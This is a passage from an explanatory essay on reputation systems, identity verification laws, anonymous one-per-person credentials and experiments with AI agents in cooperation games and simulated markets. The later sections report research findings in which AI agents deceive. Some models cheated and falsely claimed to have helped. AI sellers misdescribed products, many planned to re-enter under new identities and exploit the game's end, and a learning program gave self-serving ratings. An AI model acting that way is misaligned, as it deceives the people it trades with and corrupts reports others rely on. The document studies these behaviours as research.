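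A lending experiment provides direct evidence that lasting bans can change behaviour. For *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (2012), Xavier Giné, Jessica Goldberg and Dean Yang worked with a lender to farmers in Malawi, where borrowers who defaulted could apply again under another name. They fingerprinted loan applicants in randomly chosen farmers' clubs and explained that the lender could use the prints to recognise defaulters. Among the borrowers most likely to default, those who were fingerprinted repaid much more of their loans. Fingerprinting made no difference to the other borrowers, who were repaying anyway.

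The fingerprints worked like a permanent pseudonym in Friedman and Resnick's model, so the lender did not need a court for this. The experiment supports identity checks, but it also suggests that much of their benefit may come from preventing people from replacing their accounts.

Even an imperfect check can deter small frauds. A banned seller may be able to rent somebody else's verified account, but the rent works like an entry fee. About 22 units would be enough to deter the bookseller. Unlike an ordinary entry fee, it costs honest newcomers almost nothing, because they can use their own documents. But even a rent of 500 units won't stop somebody who can steal 5,000 with each account.

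Finally, some losses are so large that even a small chance of being cheated is unacceptable. A seller who cheats in 3 percent of deals still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 deals in a row honestly. A 3 percent risk is acceptable when buying used books, but not when a family is paying a deposit on a house. A seller may also behave well until a large enough order arrives. AsiaOne's *Man loses $700 in alleged Carousell MacBook scam* (2026) describes a buyer in Singapore who relied on a seller's 100-plus reviews and says he lost his money. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates that a long record doesn't guarantee the next sale will be honest.

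In such cases, a legal name is useful mainly because it leads to other information. Parents hiring a babysitter can use it to request a criminal record check, and a homeowner can use it to look up an electrician's licence. Ratings can't replace these records because past customers may never have discovered the danger.

### Laws that make platforms identify sellers

The United States and the European Union now require marketplaces to know who many of their sellers are.

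| | INFORM Consumers Act (US) | Digital Services Act, Article 30 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | June 2023 | February 2024 |
| Sellers covered | Those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue from new or unused consumer goods in a 12-month period | All traders, whatever their sales, but not private individuals |
| What the platform must collect | Bank account, tax number and contact details | Name, contact details, identity document or electronic identification, payment account and any trade register number |
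| What buyers can see | Name, address and contact details of covered sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue, with some exceptions | Name, contact details and any trade register number |
| Main exemption for platforms | None for small marketplaces | Micro and small enterprises |

Under the American law, the platform must also verify the information within ten days and suspend sellers who refuse to provide it. The European law requires the platform to make "best efforts" to check that the information is reliable, for example against official databases, and to suspend traders who don't correct errors.

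Both laws leave out many of the sellers who are hardest to control with a score. The European rule doesn't cover a private person who sells one laptop, and who has no record to protect, unlike a business with hundreds of sales a year, which usually has a valuable one. The American thresholds don't count used goods, so they would not reach even a large dealer in second-hand books. However, a major aim of the American law was to stop the sale of stolen and counterfeit goods. Scores can't help with this because buyers may rate such goods highly without knowing where they came from, but the police can use a seller's name and bank account.

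There is little evidence yet on whether either law has reduced fraud. In September 2025, the shopping platform Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claim that it had violated the INFORM Consumers Act. The settlement shows that the regulator enforces the law, but not that buyers are safer.

Singapore is also requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must comply by 31 January 2027 or face fines of up to $1 million (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code*). They must compare advertisers' details with government-issued records (Chee, 2026, *New moves tackling social media ads long overdue*). This should make invented names harder to use, but it can't show whether the person behind the account is the person in the records.

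### Stolen, borrowed and leaked identities

Criminals already get around identity checks by using other people's accounts. Singapore's new laws threaten jail for people who supply their online accounts to criminals, according to The Star's *Online account mules face jail under Singapore's new anti-scam laws* (2026). A buyer dealing with such an account may see a real, verified name that isn't the seller's. The laws make lending an account riskier, which should raise the price a banned cheat has to pay for one.

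Other criminals steal or forge documents. In 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at over 300 US companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans. In 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported that a service called OnlyFake sold realistic pictures of identity documents for $15, and that its reporter had used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. A forged document can harm buyers more than no document if it makes them less careful.

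Checks also exclude honest people. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents but good reasons to keep their names private. Publishing a home-based seller's address could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner, and the American law lets some individuals withhold their street address for this reason. Scores exclude newcomers too, but newcomers can eventually earn a score, while someone without documents may never pass an identity check.

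Every platform that collects identity documents also becomes a target for thieves. In 2011, while South Korea's real-name law was in force, hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. In 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. A trader whose pseudonym is stolen can lose a good record but start again under a new name, whereas people can't easily replace their legal name, date of birth or face. This permanence makes bans effective, but it also means that victims of a leak may remain at risk of impersonation for years.

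## Can people be held to one account without giving their names?

Fingerprinting changed behaviour in Malawi because defaulters could no longer come back as somebody else. An online community could get the same benefit without displaying anyone's name by limiting each member to one account. Friedman and Resnick propose enforcing this limit with once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks who each applicant is and allows each person one identifier per social arena, such as a game site or a collection of support groups.

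### Why the option is enough

The community can make these identifiers optional. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players cheat anyone who uses an ordinary account and follow the usual rules with everyone else.

Take their prisoner's dilemma with 10 percent turnover, and the "nice" and "guilty" labels from the second section. A nice player who cheats gains 1 unit, and then has three choices:

- Accept the punishment in the next round and get −1 instead of 1. With a 90 percent chance of another round, the expected loss is 1.8.
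- Switch to ordinary accounts for good. Every partner now cheats, so the player gets 0 instead of 1 in each of the nine further rounds they can expect.
- Hide behind an ordinary account for one round and then accept the punishment, for an expected loss of about 2.5.

With all three, the cheater loses more than the 1 unit gained. But the guilty label has to stay on the identifier until its holder accepts the punishment. If it lapsed after one round, a cheater who hid for that round would lose only 0.9 and still profit.

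People who can get only one identifier in their lifetime cannot cheat and then return as newcomers, so nobody needs to charge newcomers dues. Welfare is close to 1, compared with 0.947 under dues at the same turnover. The intermediary also doesn't need to set a fee, which would be too high for the poor and too low for the rich.

An honest player loses nothing by promising not to return under another name. Anyone who refuses therefore seems to want the option of escaping a bad record, and in equilibrium nobody refuses.

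Some honest booksellers may go without the identifier because they lack documents or distrust the intermediary. Suppose 50 do, and 50 dishonest sellers refuse it. A seller without the identifier is then 50 percent likely to ship, below the 70 percent that buyers need. Buyers should avoid the whole group unless it contains at least 117 honest sellers, so honest sellers without the identifier do worse as more of their honest peers sign up. Adler and colleagues worry that readers might similarly dismiss what unverified people write online.

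### Signing a name without seeing it

The intermediary in this scheme could still reveal which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick reduce this risk with blind signatures, a cryptographic method that they explain using an envelope and carbon paper:

1. Ann types her new identifier on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name.
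2. The intermediary checks her signature and confirms that she has not already had an identifier for this arena.
3. The intermediary signs the outside of the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
4. Ann takes out the letter and shows it to other members, who recognise the intermediary's signature.

The digital version replaces the envelope with multiplication by a random number. In a toy example using RSA, a common signature method, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and keeps that exponent secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which should give back the original number.

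Ann's identifier is 5, and she picks 2 as her random number. She cubes the 2 to get 8, multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The intermediary signs the 7 and returns 28. Ann divides 28 by her random number and gets 14. Since 14 cubed leaves a remainder of 5, she now has a valid signature on her identifier, though the intermediary saw only 7 and 28. The intermediary can't work out her identifier from the 7, because an identifier of 10 and a random number of 16 would also have produced it. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits so that nobody can work out the secret power.

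The intermediary could still guess which identifier is Ann's by watching which new one appears just after her request. Friedman and Resnick suggest that people wait a random time before using their identifiers. This helps only if others have applied in the meantime.

### One credential for many sites

With the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose, Ann would enrol once and use the same credential everywhere, rather than needing a separate certificate for each arena. The issuer lets her add one public key to a list of valid keys, and she keeps the matching private key on her phone. When she joins a site, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that she holds the private key for one of the listed public keys, without revealing which one.

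Her phone also calculates a number from her credential and the site's identity. She always gets the same number at the same site, so the site can refuse her a second account or recognise her after a ban. She gets a different number at another site, and the sites cannot match the two numbers even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer.

The issuer still needs a way to notice when somebody applies twice. Adler and colleagues describe three.

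| Basis | How the issuer spots a repeat applicant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | By keeping a list of document numbers that people have already used | Excludes people without documents |
| Biometrics | By comparing a new scan with earlier ones | Requires sensitive data and trustworthy scanners |
| Vouching | By asking existing members and studying who knows whom | One person can join through several separate social circles |

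An issuer that checks documents can record that Ann's passport number has been used to get a credential without recording which one. Many passports also contain a chip with signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of a driving licence.

Biometrics could reach nearly everyone, but false matches become more common as more people enroll. Suppose ten million people have enrolled, and the scanner confuses two different people once in a billion comparisons. An honest newcomer then has about a 1 percent chance of matching someone already enrolled, in which case the issuer will treat them as a repeat applicant.

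Ford and Strauss's "pseudonym parties" address the weakness of vouching. Everyone who wants a credential attends a gathering at the same time, and because nobody can be at two gatherings at once, each person gets only one credential. The drawback is that everyone has to attend in person.

Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. But if a site accepts three issuers, one person could open three accounts. The bookseller could then cheat two buyers, gaining 20 units each time, before reaching an account worth protecting. Three accounts per person is still far better than an unlimited number. A site can reduce the problem by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each give credentials only to their own residents.

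### What people can use in late 2026

The largest system of this kind is World ID, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not enrolled before. Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* reports that by December 2024 the project said its app had more than 20 million users. However, a person can use the app without having visited an Orb. Earlier rivals were much smaller; Proof of Humanity, for example, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

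In October 2026, World made its ID app available in more than 150 countries, though users still need to visit an Orb to prove that they are human (EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026)). The same month, it began offering World ID to businesses that use Zoom. Torpey explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) that the system compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and the Zoom video, then puts a "Human" badge on the participant's picture. This protects a company against deepfakes, but it is little evidence about cooperation between strangers, since colleagues on a call usually know each other's names. Demand is also hard to judge, because some of the first firms to try the product, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's own token, and World named no bank as a customer for the related tools it launched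 for financial firms.

Governments are moving in a similar direction. British Columbia already issues a comparable credential. The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity requires every member state to offer a digital wallet by about the end of 2026. The wallet must be able to create pseudonyms, and sites must accept these unless the law requires them to identify the user. But the regulation does not limit a person to one pseudonym per site, so a site that sees only the pseudonym can't tell whether it belongs to someone it has banned.

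### What regulators objected to

World has given people cryptocurrency for enrolling, and several authorities decided that this made the enrollees' consent invalid. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. The Philippine privacy commission ordered the company to stop in 2025 and found that the payments exploited people's "socioeconomic vulnerability" (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt World App operations, data sharing*).

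The Philippine commission also called the scans "excessive and not necessary" for proving that someone is human (GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. The objection is stronger when a system only has to tell people from machines than when it has to recognise someone it has seen before. But an issuer can also find repeat applicants by checking their documents, at least among people who have documents.

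The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes, numerical summaries of people's irises, as plain text for almost ten months. The foundation replied that the codes were not personal data because it did not link them to names. It has since split each code into shares and says it can no longer put them back together.

### Lasting bans and fresh starts

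The Bavarian authority also ordered the foundation to let users erase their iris data, which creates a problem for any system that relies on uniqueness. Someone whose iris code has been erased can be scanned again at an Orb and receive a new credential, with new pseudonyms at every site. Users could then erase their data to whitewash a bad reputation. The foundation argued that letting users cancel their World ID already had significant drawbacks, and that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. The authority still insisted on an unrestricted right to erasure, and the company said it would appeal (BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024)).

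There are good reasons to let people start again. If a platform wrongly banned one honest member in a thousand each year, about 3 percent of them would lose their accounts over 30 years, and with unique credentials they could not simply open new ones. Adler and colleagues also point out that sites could use the credentials to enforce controversial rules.

Bans rarely need to last for life to deter cheating. With a 90 percent chance of another round after each one, a two-round ban is enough to deter the bookseller from stealing 20 units, and a 13-round ban is enough for 100. A platform that misses some cheating needs longer bans, but it can still match their length to the offence.

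Erasing people's data is harder, because the issuer has to remember something about a banned person to keep them out. One solution is a pseudonym party, where everybody enrols on the same day each year. The organisers don't need to store anyone's iris code, and a cheat who discards a credential has to wait for the next party to get another. But every ban then lasts at most a year, unless members have to carry their old records over.

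Lost credentials create a similar difficulty. If the issuer keeps no record of which credential belongs to Ann, it can't tell which one to cancel when she loses her phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that soon expire. But if Ann's replacement has a new key, her pseudonyms change and she loses her good ratings. A cheat could exploit this by reporting a lost phone after every ban. Replacements and renewals therefore have to produce the same pseudonyms as before, which is difficult if the issuer deliberately keeps no record of who had them.

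### Rented and forced credentials

Someone banned for cheating can also borrow another person's credential. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend out their true identities, but hiding the name may weaken this reluctance. A person who lends a verified account under their real name risks a police investigation. But if Ann rents out her credential for a site she never uses, a ban there doesn't affect her, because no other site can link the ban to her.

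Payments for iris scans suggest that renting a credential could be cheap. A Philippine official said that people received cryptocurrency worth between 2,000 pesos (about $36) and $100 (Ronda, 2025, *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection*). If people would lend their credentials for similar sums, the rent would deter only petty fraud.

An issuer or site can make it harder to lend a credential by repeatedly checking that the original holder is present. World's badge on Zoom lasts 24 hours by default, although employers can extend this to 30 days. A borrower would struggle to pass as the holder on a video call, but most shopping sites have no video to compare. Frequent checks also annoy honest users, especially those less comfortable with technology.

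Repeated checks don't protect people who act under pressure, because a violent partner or a criminal gang can force someone to pass a check every day. Pressure can also be milder, as when an employer puts an Orb in the office and asks staff to use it. Friedman and Resnick's identifiers work because anyone who refuses to use one looks suspicious, and that suspicion adds to the pressure. A government could also withhold credentials from its critics, and people might then dismiss what those critics say.

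### When a good account is for sale

Sometimes a person wants to sell an account along with its record. The economist Steven Tadelis treats names as assets that people can trade. In one of his models, which Friedman and Resnick summarise, people differ in skill and can't choose how well they perform. Skilled people sell their names to less skilled ones, so a good name becomes weaker, but not worthless, evidence of skill.

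In his other model, people can choose how to behave, and the chance to sell a name gives them a reason to behave well until they leave. Suppose the bookseller is about to make a final sale. Cheating would bring in an extra 20 units, and a score alone cannot remove that temptation because no future sales are at stake. But a clean account might sell for about 22 units, since a new seller would otherwise have to give up roughly that much in dues. Cheating would spoil the account, so the bookseller ships the book.

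The old owner's incentive works only if the sale is private. If book buyers could see that the account had changed hands, they would treat the new owner as a newcomer, and nobody would pay 22 units for the record. The incentive therefore depends on misleading the new owner's customers. The danger is limited for ordinary orders, because a cheat would pay 22 units for each account and gain only 20 with it. But on an order ten times the usual size, the cheat would gain 200.

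If a platform regularly checks that the original holder is still using an account, people can no longer sell their accounts. This protects customers from strangers with purchased records, but it also gives sellers who plan to leave the platform little reason not to cheat, since a good record no longer has any resale value.

### Trusting the issuer

Friedman and Resnick accept that each arena's intermediary will have a monopoly, because competing intermediaries would have to tell each other whom they had already served. They suggest auctioning the role to a company that agrees to charge a fixed fee and submit to regular audits.

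An issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and use them to rate its friends highly. A site could not detect this by asking who the holders are, since the system is designed to keep that secret. Adler and colleagues mention this risk and recommend outside audits and open-source software. The audits would have to look for invented people as well as duplicates. Two of their paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, which shares a founder with World, but the paper says that it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

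Even an honest issuer can't stop sites from recognising people in other ways, such as by their web browser or email address. A dishonest site could also ask Ann to upload her passport, supposedly to renew her credential.

Somebody also has to decide how widely each pseudonym should apply. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys and doesn't want customers to connect the two. Separate pseudonyms protect this seller, but they also let a cheat with one credential start with a clean record in each market. If there are 20 separate markets, a cheat who ruins their reputation in one still has a clean record in the other 19.

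### What one account per person leaves out

A buyer who has lost money to a seller with a valid credential still doesn't know whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a lawsuit requires an identifiable defendant, and that a credential alone does not provide one. Escrow or a deposit could compensate the buyer without revealing the seller's name, but a platform would have to add it separately.

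Unique accounts stop one person from posting 100 reviews, so a dishonest seller has to recruit 100 people instead, but they don't ensure that ratings are accurate. Amazon sellers already recruit reviewers this way, and each recruit could hold a genuine credential. Credentials also don't make unhappy customers more likely to speak up.

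## Do AI agents cooperate when they can see each other's reputations?

An AI agent, here a program that uses a language model to decide what to do, can buy, sell or hire on somebody's behalf. It will often deal with agents it has never met, and it may not respond to a good reputation the way people do. Researchers can study an agent's response more easily than a person's because they can run the same agent many times, control what it sees, and read the reasoning it writes before each move.

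This line of work began in 2024 with *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a helping game like Nowak and Sigmund's. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that each model played only with copies of itself and saw only last-round information about its partner and earlier partners. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that the game had a fixed end, so purely selfish players had no reason to help even if they saw every record. Later studies have mixed different models, varied what agents can see, and used games with no known last round.

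### Showing agents their partners' choices

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the prompts, they told each model to maximise its own points and called the moves "A0" and "A1" to make famous games harder to recognise.

The agents played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 2 points each, two cheats got 1 each, and a cheat paired with a cooperator got 3 while the cooperator got 0. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5 and could gain by slightly undercutting the other.

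After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. In one condition, agents kept changing partners and saw each new partner's choices from the last three rounds. In another, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helped them tell a justified refusal to cooperate from an unjustified one. In a third, they kept the same partner. The table shows how far average payoffs rose from the level where everyone cheats (0 percent) towards the level where everyone cooperates (100 percent).

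| Game | One round, no record | New partners, their choices shown | New partners, fuller history shown | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 9% | 67% | 43% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| Public goods game | 3% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 4% | 2% | 36% |
| Average | 7% | 32% | 23% | 59% |

Records helped most in the trust game, the game most like the book sale, and did not help at all in the traveler's dilemma. Keeping the same partner worked better than records in every game. Bolton and colleagues' traders and Kuwabara's students also did better with fixed partners than with feedback about strangers.

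The agents did have an incentive to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by cheating a cooperator. The act stays visible for three rounds, and if later partners cheat back in those rounds, the agent loses 1 point in each one that takes place, or 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points on average. The prompt also told agents that future partners would see their choices.

Agents were quick to punish cheating, and cheated 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had cheated in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. If agents treated newcomers this well in an established market, a new account would be worth more than a good record. The experiment doesn't show whether they would, because all the agents started together and so lacked a history only in the first round. By the time they had records,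 some had been cheated and may have become more cautious with everybody.

Their written reasoning fits this explanation. When partners changed, the agents expressed uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58 percent of decisions, but never a wish to return good or bad treatment in kind.

A longer expected future also seemed to make records less effective, although theory predicts the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents achieved 54 percent of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70 percent, but only 32 percent when it was 90 percent. Part of the reason may be that Tewolde and colleagues weight each round by how likely it is to be reached. The first round counts for about 30 percent of the total in the shorter game and about 10 percent in the longer one. If cooperation fades over time, the longer game will score lower even if agents behave identically in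 both.

The evidence that fuller histories do harm comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of history length and expected future, and the fuller history did better in two and worse in three. It is safer to conclude that the extra information didn't help than that it did harm. People in Milinski's experiments also seemed to ignore information that would have let them recognise a justified refusal.

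Arrangements that needed no record worked best. In one, agents could let a mediator choose their moves under a published plan, such as cooperating only if everybody had delegated to it. This achieved 70 percent of the possible gain. In another, agents could sign a contract to pay each other depending on their moves, which achieved 80 percent. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever model earned more. In this simulation, mediators, contracts and fixed partners all produced nearly full cooperation, but the method could not be applied to reputation.

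### Letting agents gossip

Zhu and colleagues had much more success with written messages. Their main test was a helping game in which no pair met twice. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Agents also kept notes on their own experience and reflected on them before acting. Each agent was told to maximise its own long-term payoff.

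| Model | Type | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

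With gossip, cooperation rose on average from about 6 to 86 percent. The results for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini varied widely between runs, and each model was run only five times. Gossip also raised earnings in an investment game and a simulated product market.

The models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly responded to incentives as theory predicts. They refused to help without gossip, and mostly refused even with gossip when the game had a known last round. They cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more. Some chat models helped even in the game with a known end, where helping did not increase their own payoff, so high cooperation is not always evidence that a reputation system works.

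### Why did gossip work better than records?

No model appears in both studies, so differences between models could explain part of the gap. But nearly all of the models cheated when they had no information about their partners, so Zhu and colleagues probably didn't just choose more cooperative ones.

The mix of models may matter more. Tewolde and colleagues put different models together, while Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, apparently from groups of identical agents. An agent grouped with copies of itself is more likely to meet partners that interpret a record the same way it does. In a mixed group, a few agents that habitually cheat can lead others to refuse to cooperate, and those refusals then look like cheating in the records of the agents that refused.

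The games also differed. Low scores in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma pull down the *CoopEval* average, and the gossip study's main test includes neither game. But even in the prisoner's dilemma, records produced only 41 percent of the possible gain.

The weight of future rounds is a weaker explanation. Zhu and colleagues' agents valued each round at 99 percent of the one before, while agents in *CoopEval* had an 80 percent chance of another round. Both figures are high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and a longer expected future did not help in *CoopEval*. But the number of rounds actually played may have mattered. Each of Zhu and colleagues' agents was a donor only four times, while *CoopEval* ran for 15 rounds, which left more time for cooperation to break down.

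The best evidence is about the form of the information, because Zhu and colleagues varied only that in their experiment. Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could post only a 1 or a 0 and the agents weren't told what these meant. When the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models still cooperated less than they had with gossip. A written message can convey whether the writer thought an act was fair and how others should respond. In *CoopEval*, agents had to work this out for themselves from lists of "A0" and "A1".

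Accuracy can't explain the advantage of gossip. The records in *CoopEval* were always true, while gossiping agents sometimes praised cheats or criticised helpers.

The instructions differed too. Zhu and colleagues gave agents time to reflect and, optionally, a summary of what game theory predicts. Some weaker models did worse when either was removed, but most of the cooperation remained. A tougher test is to let agents discover the value of a reputation for themselves. The merchants in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) are told that their sales depend on a star rating, but their prompt does not mention that false claims lower it.

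The result with explained ratings is the most relevant to online markets, since most platforms publish a score and explain what it means. It suggests that a simple score can be enough for some models, while others also need written reviews.

### Models as judges

A platform could also ask a language model to read reports and decide who deserves a good reputation. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) examined which rules models apply when judging donors in a helping game, and whether those rules would support cooperation (*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the question to groups of three (*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*).

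Wei and colleagues modelled a public goods game and found that the 128 most robust rules for judging players share a core, which they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both partners have good reputations. If exactly one is bad, a good player should be able to refuse without losing their good reputation.

Wei and colleagues described individual moves to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether each was acceptable, with 50 runs per case. Given only basic information, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, whoever the partners were. This is close to image scoring, so the models would penalise Ann for refusing to help Bob.

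Wei and colleagues then gave the models more guidance, either by describing successful rules for pairs or by explaining that refusing can sometimes deter free riders. Both kinds of guidance made the models more willing to approve of refusals, especially when both partners were bad. When only one partner was bad, the models still approved in only a minority of cases.

That gap matters because free riders start out rare. If 1 percent of players are free riders, an honest player has exactly one free-riding partner in about 2 percent of rounds and two in only 0.01 percent. A judge who approves of refusals only when both partners are bad would therefore protect honest players in about 1 of every 200 rounds in which they need it.

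Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving", but the models also judge players harshly for refusing to be exploited. The models judged written descriptions rather than playing the game, so the test can't show how much cooperation would be lost. A platform could avoid the problem by telling the model exactly which rule to apply.

### Learning to manage a reputation

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reputation. A program without that background has to learn the value of reputation from experience, which is difficult because the reward for helping one partner may come much later, from someone who heard about it from that partner. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) built a learning program to deal with this delay.

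The program builds a model of each of the other players from how they act and rate each other. It uses these models to calculate how a slightly larger gift today would change its own reputation, how that would change other players' later gifts, and how much it would earn as a result. It makes the same calculation for the ratings it gives.

In the main test, the program faced one player who never gave and another who gave more when both of them had good reputations. It earned 99 percent of a benchmark based on full cooperation. Standard learning methods settled on giving almost nothing, whatever the partner's reputation. When each pair could interact only once in each role, so that giving could bring a reward only through reputation, the program's result fell to 79 percent.

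The program learned to give ratings that increased its own earnings, not simply honest ones, because it had to improve the generous player's reputation to receive larger gifts. In a prisoner's dilemma against two partners who used stern-judging, it also learned to cheat partners in good standing when doing so earned it more. The other players followed fixed scripts, so Lin and colleagues show that a program can learn to do well in an existing reputation system, but not that a group of such programs would keep cooperating.

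### False reports

Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lies as well as honest mistakes. They added two attackers that always cheated, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping those that kept cheating them.

In another test, donors could report on their own behaviour. The strongest reasoning models remained mostly cooperative and honest. Some weaker models cheated and claimed to have helped, which reduced their earnings in the long run.

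The two attackers behaved much like two accounts with one owner. But a real owner could open 1,000 accounts and outnumber the honest reports with false ones, which none of these experiments allows. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found inflated scores outside experiments, in a public registry of AI agents.

### AI sellers with ratings

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. The platform fixed the prices, and sellers chose whether to make a good or a poor product and how to describe it. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a good product and $1 for a poor one. Selling a poor product as a good one earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers saw how many positive and negative ratings each seller had, but ratings appeared after a delay.

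In half of the comparison, sellers could also attach a warrant, an $8 deposit, to a product they advertised as good. A buyer who suspected the description was false could pay $1 to challenge it and received the deposit if the challenge succeeded.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales with a false description | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
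| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With ratings alone, about 13 percent of sales involved a false description, compared with 3 percent when warrants were available. Most sales were honest even without warrants, although lying was more profitable on any single sale. The experiment had no market without ratings, so it can't show how much of that honesty the ratings produced.

A warrant can deter a seller from lying even when the seller has no future sales to protect. If buyers challenge a false description with probability f, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8f by lying and 4 by honestly selling a good product, so honesty earns more when f is above one quarter. But sellers don't have to offer a warrant, and the protection weakened when Lei and colleagues told sellers about a price war. False sales then averaged 8 per run with warrants and 10 without them, too small a difference to distinguish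 from chance in five runs.

In a 2025 experiment by Swapneel Mehta and colleagues, which Lei and colleagues summarise, AI sellers dealt with human buyers. The sellers advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. The simulation with AI buyers produced a similar pattern, but the two studies are not fully independent because Mehta worked on both. Neither tested AI buyers with human sellers. The results could be different there, because an AI buyer can easily read every review, whereas many of Swanson's customers on eBay seem to have looked only at the total.

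### What if an agent can start again?

The experiments with records and gossip all used fixed pseudonyms. An agent that cheated in *CoopEval* or the gossip study could not escape its record by taking a new name, so these results show how agents behave when cooperation is easier to sustain.

To study replaceable accounts, Lei and colleagues questioned sellers before they acted. On average, 63 percent intended to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and all of them planned to exploit the end of the game. Nobody had told them to do either. The researchers also report seeing strategic re-entry, but the 63 percent figure measures plans, and the questions may have suggested the idea to some sellers.

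Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, use an economic model to work out when an agent would profit from cheating. In their model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. If an agent keeps 5 percent of the money it handles, it would need 20 rounds of honest work to earn what it could steal in one. If it could win back the same amount of business with a new account within ten rounds, it would lose at most ten rounds of fees by cheating, so its score would not deter it.

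A deposit can make cheating unprofitable again, but Gatta and colleagues point out that it also makes honest work more expensive. An agent that has to tie up money for every job may put less effort into the work, so a larger deposit could reduce theft but also lower the quality of honest service.

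## Do public scores for AI agents work without identity checks?

Outside the laboratory, an AI agent's owner can often open as many accounts as they like. The main real-world test of public scores so far is ERC-8004, a standard for publishing AI agents' identities and ratings on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on 29 January 2026, and people had registered more than 550,000 agents by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

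### What ERC-8004 records

The standard describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can sell. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and the reviewer can link to evidence such as proof of payment. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts that operate it.
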